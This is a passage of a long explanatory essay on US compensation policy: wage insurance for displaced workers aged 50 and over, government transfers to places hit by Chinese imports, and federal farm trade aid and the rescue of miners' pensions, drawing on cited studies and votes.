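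Suppose a plant closes and a machinist aged 52 goes from a job paying 44,000 dollars a year to one paying 36,000. Wage insurance pays half of the 8,000-dollar gap each year for two years, or 8,000 dollars in total. Because half the gap for two years equals one full year's gap, the 10,000-dollar maximum affects only people whose pay falls by more than 10,000 a year. Someone who drops from 64,000 to 44,000 reaches the maximum and gets back a quarter of what they lose over the two years, while the machinist gets back half. Someone who drops from 80,000 to 51,000 gets nothing, because the new salary is too high.

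A colleague aged 49 who moves to the same new job loses the same 16,000 dollars over two years but, under the 2002 rules, receives no wage insurance. The colleague could have taken TAA's training and extended unemployment benefits, but only by staying out of full-time work. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) reports that, from 2011, people who took a new job before 50 could start collecting wage insurance when they turned 50. A colleague who turned 50 six months into the job would then have received 18 months of payments, or 6,000 dollars.

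### Why the line was at 50

The stated reason for the age limit was that retraining pays less for older workers. U.S. Department of Labor guidance from 2003 described the benefit as for people "for whom retraining may not be appropriate". If a course costs a worker 15,000 dollars in lost wages and then raises pay by 1,500 a year, it takes ten years to break even, which makes it a good investment at 35 but a poor one at 57. The Congressional Research Service (2008) added that older displaced workers were more likely to leave the labour force than to find a new job, and that the prospect of much lower pay discouraged them from looking.

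This is a good reason to offer people aged 50 and over an alternative to training, but a weaker reason to refuse the same choice to people of 49. Still, there is little evidence in the legislative record that Congress was simply favouring a group that votes.

Economists at the Brookings Institution had been proposing wage insurance since 1984, mostly for displaced workers of any age, according to Wandner (2016), in *Wage Insurance as a Policy Option in the United States*. Some suggested paying older or long-serving workers a larger share of their loss. In the spring of 2002, Wandner designed an experiment for the Labor Department with about 10,000 TAA participants and set the minimum age at 50. The Senate Finance Committee meanwhile wrote its own version, which replaced the experiment but kept the age. An electoral motive for choosing 50 seems unlikely, because an official planning an experiment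 has no votes to gain from it.

The Senate debated the provision on 16 May 2002, when Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, tried to strike it from the trade bill. Max Baucus, the Democratic chairman of the Finance Committee, argued that older workers were the hardest to re-employ and lost the most pay (Congressional Record, 2002). Critics had already called the programme age discrimination, and Baucus said that if this was a serious concern, he would gladly extend it to workers of all ages. He risked little by offering this, since Gregg wanted to remove the provision entirely, but a senator who meant to reward older voters would probably not have made the offer. Tom Daschle, the majority leader, said that retraining might be a lifeline at 35 but was largely an empty promise at 53. Gregg, closing the debate, argued that paying older workers to take worse jobs went against age discrimination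 laws.

Money is a better explanation for the age limit. Phil Gramm, who negotiated for the Republicans, said he had got the funding cut from 100 million dollars to 50 million and the programme's life from five years to two. He called the provision "rotten, stinking" but refused to vote against a deal he had made. Wandner cites an estimate that covering all displaced workers, whatever the cause of their displacement, would have cost 3 billion dollars in 1999. A pilot of 50 million dollars had to exclude most of them, and age was an easy way to do it.

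Fred Thompson of Tennessee, who opposed the bill, accused its supporters of courting a "constituent group, in this election year", by which he meant everyone who lost work to trade, whatever their age. Opponents also did not treat older workers as especially deserving. Gregg imagined a 50-year-old from the north moving somewhere warm to work as an assistant golf pro and receiving 5,000 dollars a year from taxpayers.

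Several later attempts to change the age limit failed. A 2007 bill from Baucus would have lowered it to 40, and another from Charles Schumer and Jim McDermott would have covered almost all displaced workers, paid for by a tax on employers. Neither passed. In 2009 Congress relaxed most of the other conditions but kept the age limit. In 2016 Barack Obama proposed covering displaced workers of any age who had spent at least three years in their old job, and Congress did not act on it. That the limit survived is the best evidence for the political reading, though each proposal would also have made the program cost more.

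### Low take-up in the United States and Germany

Few people used wage insurance at first. Wandner reports that only 4 to 5 per cent of eligible workers took it up in late 2005, and that between 2,000 and 4,000 people a year received it from 2005 to 2007. Many eligible workers had never heard of it, some could not find a job within the 26-week limit, and others did not want to give up training and its long income support. Congress may have had older voters in mind, but wage insurance cannot have won many of them over when so many did not know it existed.

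Germany had a similar scheme for displaced workers aged 50 and over, *Entgeltsicherung* ("pay protection"). It paid half of the wage gap in the first year and 30 per cent in the second. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) describe an experiment in which researchers sent information about the scheme to people who might qualify. Awareness rose, but take-up increased only slightly and stayed low. The main obstacle may have been that workers had to apply before starting their new job. Researchers in other German studies attributed the low take-up to job agencies that gave little attention to programmes for older workers, and to the difficulty of getting approval for jobs outside collective wage agreements.

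The 2009 changes to wage insurance in the US suggest that its design matters more than the idea itself. Without the 26-week deadline, more than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. In Virginia, 30 per cent of displaced workers aged 50 to 54 collected wage insurance. The data cover only people who received a government employment service, so the share among everyone eligible was lower.

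### What happened on either side of 50

Hyman and colleagues used the age rule to measure the effect of wage insurance by comparing laid-off workers just over 50, who were eligible, with those just under 50, who were not. The two groups should otherwise be alike, because a plant closing does not depend on workers' exact ages. The study linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms in 24 states and the District of Columbia. It left out people who turned 50 soon after losing their jobs, since they could qualify for part of the benefit, and projected the trend among younger workers up to age 50.

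Comparing workers on either side of 50 cannot by itself isolate the effect of wage insurance, because disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50 and draws some people out of work. The researchers therefore split their sample. About 28,000 workers had certified petitions and could use wage insurance if they were old enough. The other 48,500 had petitions that the Labor Department denied, so they faced the same disability rules without wage insurance.

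Two years after the job loss, employment was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it among certified workers, but 7.7 points lower among denied workers. The difference, roughly 16 points, is the effect of wage insurance. Estimates across the first two years ranged from 8 to 17 points, and they faded to zero after four years. Not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned $18,260 more over the four years than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. About two-thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work, since the first spell without a job was about three months shorter.

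Nearly half of the employment effect therefore comes from the fall among denied workers, so it matters whether disability insurance explains that fall. The researchers checked this at 55, when the disability rules ease again but wage insurance does not change. Employment among certified workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among denied workers at 50, as their explanation predicts. A more cautious estimate leaves out the denied workers. The chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a summary of the study, shows a gain of about 10,000 dollars over four years among certified workers alone.

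The programme also paid for itself. For each eligible worker, the government gained about 10,800 dollars from higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits, and spent roughly 3,000 dollars on wage insurance and 150 on administration. The result holds with the more cautious estimate. But slightly over half of the gain came from lower spending on unemployment benefits, and TAA's benefits lasted far longer than the usual 26 weeks. The researchers' simulations suggest that wage insurance would speed up the return to work almost as much for workers with ordinary benefits, though it would save the government less.

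In 2002, Senator Baucus correctly predicted that wage insurance would cost less than ordinary TAA benefits. Opponents feared that people would settle for easy, badly paid jobs, but the study found no fall in the pay or quality of new jobs. A subsidy should make workers more willing to accept a low offer, but taking a job sooner should also help them, because offers tend to get worse the longer a person is out of work. The two effects seem to have cancelled out. Supporters had hoped that wage insurance would move people into growing industries, and there is no sign that it did. Senator Thompson put the chance of Congress ever cancelling the programme at "zero", but it lasted less than twenty years.

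### Larger schemes and younger workers

Fewer than 0.3 per cent of new unemployment claimants were eligible for wage insurance, and employers generally did not know which of their workers received it, so they had no reason to offer less and let the government make up the difference. If every displaced worker qualified, employers could expect many applicants to have a subsidy, and Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a New York Fed blog post by the same researchers, warns that they might lower their offers. Subsidised workers might also take jobs that others would have got. A study of such a small programme reveals little about either effect, so the finding that it paid for itself may not carry over to a national scheme.

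The comparison at 50 is even less informative about young workers, because it measures the effect on people close to the age limit, who had typically been with one employer for years. The average displaced worker in the US is about 40. Hyman and colleagues suggest that younger workers might respond more by changing industry, because they have longer to benefit from learning a new trade. They might also do worse if the payment led them to skip training that would have raised their pay for thirty years. The Virginia study found that workers aged 45 to 49, most of whom trained, had roughly the same employment several years later as workers aged 50 to 54, and slightly higher earnings relative to their old pay. Wage insurance therefore looks like a reasonable substitute for training at about 50, but the study doesn't show whether it would be one at 30.

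A 23-year-old who cannot find a first job would receive nothing even if Congress abolished the age limit, because someone who has never worked has no old wage to compare with a new one.

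## Where government money went after the China shock

Trade Adjustment Assistance and its wage insurance reached few of the people who lost work to Chinese imports. Other government programmes paid out far more in the places where those jobs were lost, although Congress had designed none of them for workers displaced by trade. Most of the extra money came from Social Security and government health programmes, mainly Medicare, which covers people who are disabled or aged 65 and over.

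China's market reforms drove the China shock, which lasted from the early 1990s to about 2010. The United States contributed by granting China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2025, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*). These three economists and their co-authors have produced most of the evidence on what happened to the places that competed with the imports.

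### Measuring the shock by place

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They did this because comparing the whole country before and after would mix the effect of imports with everything else that changed after 1990. Some zones specialised in the furniture, toys or clothing that China came to export, while others made different goods or had few factories.

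A zone's exposure is its share of the rise in US imports from China, summed over industries and divided by its number of workers. Its share of the rise in each industry equals its share of that industry's national workforce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a zone has 100,000 workers and 2 per cent of the country's furniture jobs. If furniture imports from China rise by 5 billion dollars, the zone's share is 100 million, or 1,000 dollars per worker. In the median zone, exposure actually rose by 890 dollars per worker in the 1990s, and between 2000 and 2007 it rose at a rate of 2,110 dollars per worker per decade.

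Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, and that demand helps local factories and hides some of the damage. The researchers therefore predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. The prediction should reflect changes in China rather than in American demand, unless demand in all the rich countries moved together. A separate method that removes the effect of demand in the importing country gave similar results.

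For each $1,000 of exposure per worker, the share of working-age people with a factory job fell by 0.6 percentage points, and the share with any job fell by almost 0.8. The losses were about equal among people aged 16 to 34, 35 to 49 and 50 to 64.

Comparisons of this kind measure differences between places, so they cannot give a national total on their own. If Chinese imports lowered prices or weakened demand equally everywhere, the gap between Providence, one of the most exposed large cities, and Orlando, one of the least, would stay the same. The researchers estimate that Chinese competition eliminated about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, roughly a fifth of the sector's decline. That total assumes that a zone with no exposure lost no manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition, which the method cannot check.

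### What each programme paid, 1990 to 2007

For each 1,000 dollars of exposure per worker, annual government payments rose by about 58 dollars per resident, counting children and retirees:

| Programme | Extra dollars per resident per year | Standard error | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | 18.27 | 11.84 | 32% |
| Social Security retirement | 10.00 | 5.45 | 17% |
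| Disability insurance | 8.40 | 2.21 | 15% |
| Income assistance for poor households | 7.20 | 2.35 | 12% |
| Education and training aid | 3.71 | 1.44 | 6% |
| Unemployment insurance | 3.42 | 2.26 | 6% |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.4% |
| Everything else | 6.50 | – | 11% |
| All payments to individuals | 57.73 | 18.41 | 100% |

Spending on disability insurance grew by more than thirty times as many dollars as spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). TAA grew the most in proportion to its size, by about 14 per cent for each 1,000 dollars of import exposure, compared with 2 per cent for disability insurance, but it started from about 2 dollars per resident.

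The estimate for medical benefits is the largest, but its margin of error includes zero. The disability estimate is among the most precise. TAA payments are published only by state, so the researchers divided each state's total among its zones in proportion to unemployment benefits. A better count might change the 23-cent estimate, but TAA spent too little for the change to matter.

Autor and colleagues calculate that about one in ten of the people who lost employment because of import competition ended up on disability insurance. They think it likely that most were older and had no college education, but could not test this without local disability figures by age. Employment figures by age are consistent with this. Among people aged 50 to 64, 84 per cent of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labour force rather than looking for work, compared with 68 per cent among those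 aged 16 to 34.

Earnings fell much more than payments rose. Annual wages and salaries dropped by about $549 per working-age adult for each $1,000 of exposure. Roughly two-thirds of residents are of working age, so the loss was about $360 per resident, and the extra $58 in payments replaced around a sixth of it. Excluding medical benefits, which go to hospitals and doctors, the share was closer to a ninth.

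### The same places in 2019

The import surge levelled off around 2010, so the affected places had nearly a decade to recover before the pandemic. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, followed these places to 2019 and found little recovery. In this study they measured exposure by the rise in Chinese goods as a share of US spending on each industry's products, weighted by local employment. The average commuting zone saw a rise of about 0.9 percentage points per decade.

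Factory jobs did not return, and about 86 per cent of the loss ended up as a lower overall employment rate. Personal income per head, which includes government payments, grew by about 2.7 per cent less between 2000 and 2019 for each percentage point of exposure.

Annual transfers rose by 257 dollars per resident for each point of exposure. Social Security, including disability insurance, and Medicare accounted for 201 dollars of that, or 78 per cent. Medicaid and income assistance for poor households did not rise measurably, although the people in these places had become poorer. The 2013 study had found a clear rise in income assistance. It covered the 1990s, before or just after Congress tightened cash welfare, which may explain part of the difference.

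Autor and colleagues conclude that transfers offset the loss of income "only minimally". They describe the effect of Trade Adjustment Assistance on income per head in exposed areas as "vanishingly small", according to Brookings' summary of their paper, *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021).

The closest thing to a precise estimate of how much lost income transfers replace comes from a study of recessions. Hershbein and Stuart (2022), in *Place-Based Consequences of Person-Based Transfers*, compared metropolitan areas that suffered more and less in five national recessions between 1973 and 2009. Transfers replaced 16 per cent of the long-run loss in earnings per person. Unemployment insurance rose first and then faded, and after several years medical, retirement and disability benefits made up nearly all of the increase. Recessions and Chinese imports hit different mixes of workers,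 so the match with the rough one-sixth above may be partly coincidence.

Even a sixth probably overstates what displaced workers received. Hershbein and Stuart found that the harder-hit areas grew older, which explains a substantial part of the long-run rise in transfers. When young adults leave a town, Social Security payments per resident rise even if no laid-off worker there makes a claim. They also cite a 2019 study by the economist Danny Yagan, which followed individuals through the Great Recession and found no significant rise in disability claims among people from harder-hit places. For the China shock, nobody seems to have separated payments to displaced workers from payments to their retired neighbours.

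### Benefits that open with age or ill health

Losing a job does not qualify anyone for disability insurance. The Social Security Administration first turns down applicants who still earn more than a set amount, or whose condition is mild or unlikely to last a year. It then approves those whose condition is on its list of severe impairments. For everyone else, it asks whether they could still do work they did in recent years and, if not, whether they could adapt to another kind of work.

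Age matters at the last step. The agency's rules, which date from the late 1970s, combine the most demanding work a person can manage with their age, education and skills. For someone who finished high school, can no longer do the old job and has no skills that would carry over to a new one, they work as follows:

| Age | Can do only sedentary work | Can do only light work |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Not disabled | Not disabled |
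| 50 to 54 | Disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 and over | Disabled | Disabled |

Two machinists aged 49 and 50, with the same bad back and the same schooling, can get opposite decisions on disability insurance, because applicants have a much better chance of approval from age 50. The Social Security Administration does not consider whether anyone would hire them. But many people with a bad back keep working as long as their plant stays open and their employer lets them avoid the heaviest jobs. When the plant closes, disability insurance may be worth more to them than any job they can find. Autor and colleagues therefore say that disability insurance implicitly insures workers against trade.

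Most people who start receiving disability insurance stay on it until they reach retirement age or die, and they get Medicare after two years. Social Security retirement benefits are available from age 62, and Medicare from 65 for people without a disability. A 58-year-old who loses a job in a furniture factory may therefore have an income from one programme or another for life. A healthy 30-year-old from the same factory gets unemployment insurance, normally for up to 26 weeks, and possibly Trade Adjustment Assistance.

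None of the older worker's benefits required proof that imports had caused the job loss. The law obliges the government to pay everyone who qualifies, so spending in the exposed places rose without Congress having to vote for it. TAA, which depended on petitions and renewals, stayed small throughout the China shock.

Permanent programmes sometimes need a vote in Congress to keep paying full benefits. In 2015 the disability insurance trust fund was running out, and without a vote, payments to millions of people already receiving them would have fallen by about a fifth the following year. Congress moved payroll tax revenue from the retirement fund, and the payments continued in full. When TAA lapsed in 2022, by contrast, the people who lost out were mostly those who had not yet begun to collect.

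Older displaced workers did better than younger ones, who had no programme comparable to Social Security or Medicare. The age rules were in place before the China shock, and civil servants wrote the ones for disability. Congress never decided to use Social Security to compensate people for Chinese imports. Older voters may help to keep Social Security and Medicare generous, and if so, displaced workers in their fifties and sixties benefited from older voters' political strength, which had nothing to do with trade.

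### Who left and who found work

Workers in declining towns mostly did not move to places with more jobs, as economists had once expected. Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that import competition from China measurably reduced the population of only two groups, people born abroad and US-born people aged 25 to 39. Between 2000 and 2019, the number of residents aged 25 to 39 grew by about 4 percentage points less in a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports than in one at the 25th. They found no clear effect on the overall number of residents aged 18 to 24 or 40 to 64.

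Education made a large difference to how places adjusted. In 2000, 43 per cent of working-age people in Hickory, North Carolina, worked in manufacturing and 16 per cent had a bachelor's degree. Raleigh, in the same state, was also among the zones most exposed to imports, but 17 per cent worked in manufacturing and 34 per cent had a degree. In zones with relatively many graduates, such as Raleigh, the working-age population shrank in response to imports and employment rates recovered. In places like Hickory, people stayed and jobs outside manufacturing disappeared as well. Transfers rose in both kinds of zone, mostly through Social Security and Medicare.

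The finding about young natives has become less certain. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites newer estimates by the same team in which the number of native-born residents did not respond to the shock at any point. The paper itself uses Census Bureau records that follow workers from job to job between 2000 and 2019. Workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere, and workers elsewhere became less likely to take a job in an exposed zone. Any drop in the number of young adults may therefore have happened because fewer arrived, not because more left.

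The 2025 study also revises earlier findings about the local economy. In a zone with exposure one standard deviation above the average, manufacturing had lost one job in seven by 2019. But after 2010, jobs outside manufacturing grew much faster there than in other places, and by 2019 they had more than made up for the loss. The population also grew, so the employment rate was still about one percentage point lower in 2019, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

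Workers under 40 and over 40 lost factory jobs in roughly equal numbers, but later job gains were much larger among older workers. As a share of the working-age population in 2000, employment rose by 1.6 percentage points among people aged 40 to 64 and by 0.4 points among those aged 18 to 39. Until 2015, the younger group accounted for all of the net losses.

Older factory workers did not necessarily find new jobs. Less than 15 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment came from workers moving to other sectors. According to the abstract of the study by Autor and colleagues, the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, while existing workers "age in place", meaning that they stay put and grow older. The age figures are compatible with this because they count who holds a job in a given year. Someone who was 25 in 2000 was 44 in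 2019, and an exposed zone kept more of its older workers and attracted fewer young white ones.

More than 95 per cent of the net gain in jobs went to college graduates, and women gained far more than men. Almost all the net losses were among White and Black Americans without a degree. The new jobs were mostly in schools, health care, shops and restaurants, and 62 per cent of the net increase was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Autor and colleagues suggest that many of these jobs serve local families and older residents who no longer work. If they are right, Medicare and Social Security also helped keep younger people in these towns employed, by paying for older residents' care and groceries.

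### How large the shock was, and who gained

Critics accept that some towns suffered badly but question how much the shock mattered nationally. In a published comment on the follow-up study, Bertrand (2021) raised doubts about how much of the decline in American manufacturing since 2000 the shock explains, but accepted that it may have left some communities "economically battered". The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, reports estimates of 2 to 2.4 million jobs lost, 985,000 of them in manufacturing. Over twelve years that is at most 200,000 jobs a year, while American employers normally lay off more than a million people a month.

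A related objection is that automation would have closed the factories anyway. Autor and colleagues answer that the zones most exposed to automation mostly differed from those most exposed to Chinese imports, and that technological change did not suddenly speed up after 2001. Both points seem right about timing and place, but they do not establish how many of the jobs would have survived until 2019 without the imports.

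The critics were right on at least one point, that exposed places had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than other places. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported this in 2019. Autor and his co-authors looked for the effect in 2021 and did not find it, but they found it in 2025 with better data.

The imports also made goods cheaper. Economic models of trade put the average gain in real income at about 0.2 per cent, while a study of consumer prices by Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager implies that prices fell by about 1.25 per cent. The number of places that ended up worse off depends heavily on which figure is closer:

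| Assumed gain from trade with China | Commuting zones worse off | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

These are averages for whole zones, so they leave out people who lost their jobs in places that gained overall. They also leave out housing, although rents fell in the exposed zones, which helped tenants and hurt owners.

Even by the smallest estimate, the gain would have left plenty of money for compensation. A gain of 0.22 per cent of personal income is more than 25 billion dollars a year, while TAA's appropriation in 2017 was 790 million. But for someone with an income of 50,000 dollars, it is about 110 dollars a year. Few people would notice it, and fewer would connect it with a furniture worker in Hickory. Hanson told Brookings, "Nothing in our paper challenges the idea that free trade raises gross domestic product,"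 and added that the question was which policies would prevent concentrated hardship.

### How the exposed places voted

*Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, found that counties more exposed to Chinese imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. Exposed areas also became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress. Among them, areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities made up most of the population became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The shift towards Republicans began before Donald Trump ran for president. The researchers regard the evidence as strong but not definitive.

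Transfers to these places had been rising throughout, but voters there still shifted towards Trump. Either the payments were too small to change many votes, or voters did not think of a disability cheque as compensation for a closed factory. Places where the government approved more TAA petitions shifted a little less towards Trump, which fits both explanations.

County results do not record how people of different ages voted, so it is hard to say whether the change came from displaced workers in their fifties, their children or their retired neighbours. Changes in who lived there can explain very little of it. A loss of about 4 per cent of residents aged 25 to 39 reduces the number of adults by about 1 per cent. If those adults had favoured Democrats by 20 points more than everyone else, their absence would have moved the result by about a fifth of a point. Most of the shift must therefore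 have come from residents changing their votes or from changes in who turned out.

Race and education are better-supported explanations. Autor and colleagues point out that the job losses fell heavily on white Americans without a degree, and suggest that this may partly explain the link between import exposure and support for the political extremes, particularly on the right. In studies they cite, nationalist parties in Europe also gained more in regions that lost more jobs to trade.

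The government these voters helped elect in 2016 gave them trade protection rather than compensation. The Trump administration cited the damage from Chinese imports when it raised tariffs on Chinese goods. US prices rose, but Autor and colleagues report that employment in the protected industries did not.

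## Farm aid and pension rescues in Washington, 2018 to 2025

While TAA was shrinking and then closing to new workers, the federal government provided several hundred billion dollars to other groups that had lost income or were about to. Farmers, retired miners, members of failing union pension plans and retired public employees all benefited, and all four groups are older, on average, than the workforce. The largest sum, though, went to people of all ages who lost work in the pandemic.

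| Measure | Recipients | Cost | House vote | Senate vote | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm trade payments, 2018–19 | About 644,000 farms in 2019 | $23 billion | none | none | Agriculture Department's existing authority |
| Miners' pensions, December 2019 | About 87,000 retired miners and survivors | About $720 million a year | 297–120 | 71–23 | Year-end spending law |
| Pandemic unemployment benefits, from March 2020 | Tens of millions of workers | About $650 billion | voice vote | 96–0 | Emergency law, later extended |
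| Multi-employer pensions, March 2021 | 1.8 million members of 161 plans | $77.9 billion so far | 220–211 | 50–49 | Budget reconciliation |
| Social Security Fairness Act, January 2025 | About 3 million retired public employees and spouses | About $196 billion over ten years | 327–75 | 76–20 | Ordinary bill |
| Over-65 tax deduction, July 2025 | Taxpayers aged 65 and over, below an income limit | About $90 billion over four years | 218–214 | 51–50 | Budget reconciliation |
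| Farm bridge payments, December 2025 | Mainly row-crop farmers | $12 billion | none | none | Agriculture Department's existing authority |

Where a measure was part of a larger law, the votes are on the whole law.

### Aid for farmers

In 2018 Donald Trump raised tariffs on steel, aluminium and many Chinese goods, and other countries retaliated with tariffs on American exports. China's tariff on soybeans took effect on 6 July. Eighteen days later the Agriculture Department announced up to $12 billion in farm aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Policy*. A second round of payments in 2019 brought the total to $23 billion.

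Congress did not vote on either round. The department paid for both through the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government-owned corporation that can borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury to support farmers and whose losses Congress covers each year. farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, attributes the payments to the harm farmers suffered and to "domestic political concerns". News From The States describes the department as having bypassed Congress, which is fair but incomplete. Congress had recently lifted limits on how the department could use the corporation, and in 2019 it let some farmers above the income limit collect payments.

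The Government Accountability Office's audit *USDA Market Facilitation Program* (2021) explains how the department set the amounts. The department estimated the percentage by which each foreign tariff would cut purchases of an American crop, then multiplied it by a baseline of the country's past purchases. It estimated that Chinese purchases of wheat would fall by 61 per cent. The baseline in the 2018 round was China's 2017 imports, worth $391 million, so the estimated damage was $238 million.

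For 2019, officials added up China's highest annual purchases of each type of wheat between 2009 and 2018. China had bought the most durum wheat in 2017 and the most of other kinds in 2013, so the new baseline, about $1.37 billion, was higher than its total wheat purchases in any single year. The estimated damage rose to $836 million, more than twice what China had spent on American wheat in 2017. The auditors found that the baselines for 14 of 29 commodities were higher than purchases in any single year. The department replied that earlier trade barriers had already depressed exports in some years, which is reasonable but doesn't justify adding up peaks from different years.

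In 2019 the department also paid a single rate per acre in each county for all the main field crops, to avoid influencing what farmers planted. A corn farmer's payment therefore depended on what other farmers in the county grew. Payments for corn averaged $69 an acre in the South, where many farmers grow cotton and soybeans, and $29 in the West. Corn growers as a whole received about $3 billion more than the department estimated they had lost. The average payment per farm that year was $22,312, according to GAO's *USDA Market Facilitation Program* (2020).

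The department turned to the same corporation in December 2025, after a new trade war and China's near boycott of American crops. It offered $12 billion, of which up to $11 billion was for row crops such as corn, soybeans and cotton. USDA's *Trump Administration Announces $12 Billion Farmer Bridge Payments for American Farmers* (2025) describes a uniform payment formula based on planted acres, costs, yields and prices. Farmers had until 19 December to make sure their acreage reports were accurate, and could expect the money by the end of February. Trump said that tariffs would fund the payments, as AgWeb's *Christmas Comes Early* reports. If so, American importers and their customers were paying to compensate farmers for losses from the same trade policy.

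In October 2026, before the midterms, the administration announced another $8 billion through the corporation, this time for fuel costs, according to JC Post's *Details on $8 billion in relief from USDA for farmers* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration promises US farmers $15 billion in weeks before the midterms* (2026) counts about $7 billion more in loans, grants and other promises. Republicans still lost both houses. The payments may have helped them in farm states, but farmers voted before the department had published the fuel payment rates.

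### Why farmers did better than TAA workers

The government gave farmers faster and easier aid than it gave workers in TAA, though both groups had lost income because of its own trade policies. It offered farmers aid within three weeks of China's tariff, while workers waited seven years after the 1962 law for the first approved petition. Farmers had to report their acres, while workers had to win a group petition and then apply individually. TAA's tests did not count lost exports, so a factory worker whose employer lost its Chinese customers to retaliation had no claim on that ground, while a soybean farmer did. The $23 billion for farmers would have funded TAA at its 2017 level for 29 years.

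Age explains little of the difference in cost between the farm payments and TAA. The average American farmer is about 58 and the typical TAA participant in 2021 was 51, so both groups were much older than the workforce. Age may have helped farmers somewhat, because more than a third of them are 65 or over and still farming, whereas retirees could not use TAA. Payments by the acre also favour people who have had time to acquire land. GAO found that historically underserved farmers, a category that normally includes beginning farmers as well as minority farmers and others, received only 3.6 per cent of the money in 2018 and 2019.

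Trump had better reasons to pay farmers. He needed them to put up with the tariffs while he negotiated, and rural voters were an important part of his coalition. In this respect the payments resembled the bargain of 1962, but the compensation Kennedy offered depended on later Congresses and on officials who had little interest in it. Trump could pay farmers directly and had an incentive to do so before the next election.

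Party loyalty does not fully explain farm aid either. In December 2024, while Joe Biden was president, Congress included about $10 billion for crop farmers in a law to keep the government open, which passed the House by 366 to 34. According to the Agriculture Department, more than 560,000 farmers have received $9.3 billion of it. Farm states elect senators of both parties, and farmers have organisations for almost every crop. Two days after the December 2025 announcement, the department published USDA's *Nation’s Farmers, Producers, and Ag Leaders Praise President Trump’s Farmer Bridge Assistance* (2025), a collection of thanks from governors, commodity groups and farm bureaus. The collection is publicity, but TAA never had as many organisations to thank the government for it.

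Farmers are also unusual in that they kept their farms. The payments replaced part of a business's income for a year or so, which is simpler than helping someone into a new occupation at 55. The Agriculture Department's auditors found more than $800 million in improper payments in the first two rounds, according to News From The States, but the department later used the same authority again.

### The miners' pension plan

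The United Mine Workers of America pension plan is a multi-employer plan, in which several companies pay into one fund under a union contract. As coal companies went bankrupt or left, fewer paid in. By 2014 the plan had 9,218 working miners and 90,754 people drawing benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefits for United Mine Workers of America Retirees* (2017). The plan paid out $618.5 million that year and collected $97.1 million from employers.

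The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal insurer, covers failed pension plans up to a limit. For multi-employer plans, the limit is the first $11 of the monthly benefit rate plus 75 per cent of the next $33, multiplied by the worker's years of service. Someone with 30 years of service could get at most 30 × (11 + 24.75) = $1,072.50 a month. The Heritage Foundation's *The Miners Pension Protection Act* calculated that under this limit the average retired miner, on $530 a month, would lose $50, while one with 30 years of service and a $2,020 monthly pension would lose $950.

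These figures assume that the insurer had the money. In 2016 it collected $282 million in premiums for all multi-employer plans and had $2.2 billion in assets, so taking on the miners could have bankrupted it. Retirees from other failed plans would then have lost benefits too. By law, the United States is not liable for the insurer's debts, so Congress had no obligation to help.

Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Representative David McKinley, a Republican, both from West Virginia, introduced bills in 2017 to rescue miners' pensions. Manchin put the number of beneficiaries at nearly 87,000, with another 20,000 miners entitled to a pension later, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Congress Members Introduce Bill to Protect Miners Pensions*. In 2019, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, the Republican leader in the Senate, backed a rescue. The Heritage Foundation's *6 Things Every American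 Should Know About Congress' Bailout* objected that Congress was picking winners and would encourage other pension plans to be reckless.

McConnell's support allowed the rescue to go into the year-end spending law, which funded much of the government and repealed several health taxes, according to the Congressional Record (2020). Leaders had put the law's text into an unrelated bill, so the U.S. House's *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 689* (2019) lists it as the National Law Enforcement Museum Commemorative Coin Act. House Democrats voted 218 to 7 for it, and House Republicans voted 112 to 79 against it. The Senate passed it by 71 to 23, according to the AFL-CIO's *Further Consolidated Appropriations Act 2020*. Few members can have based their vote on the miners' pensions, which helped the miners.

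The money comes from the Treasury, according to *Payments to States and Tribes and UMWA Transfers FY2023 FY2025*, published by OSMRE, the Interior Department office that oversees coal mining. The Treasury paid the plan $719.6 million in fiscal year 2025, and OSMRE (2026) projects $724.2 million for 2027. The plan now receives more each year than the $640 million Congress provided for all of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 2020. The law sets the payments by formula, so Congress doesn't have to renew them.

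The decline of coal that depleted the pension fund also put younger miners out of work. A miner laid off at 40 got nothing from the rescue until pension age, so it appears to have put older people first. But retired miners were also the ones with a union, a fund with trustees and a written pension promise, and they were concentrated in a few states whose senators included the majority leader.

### The other multi-employer plans

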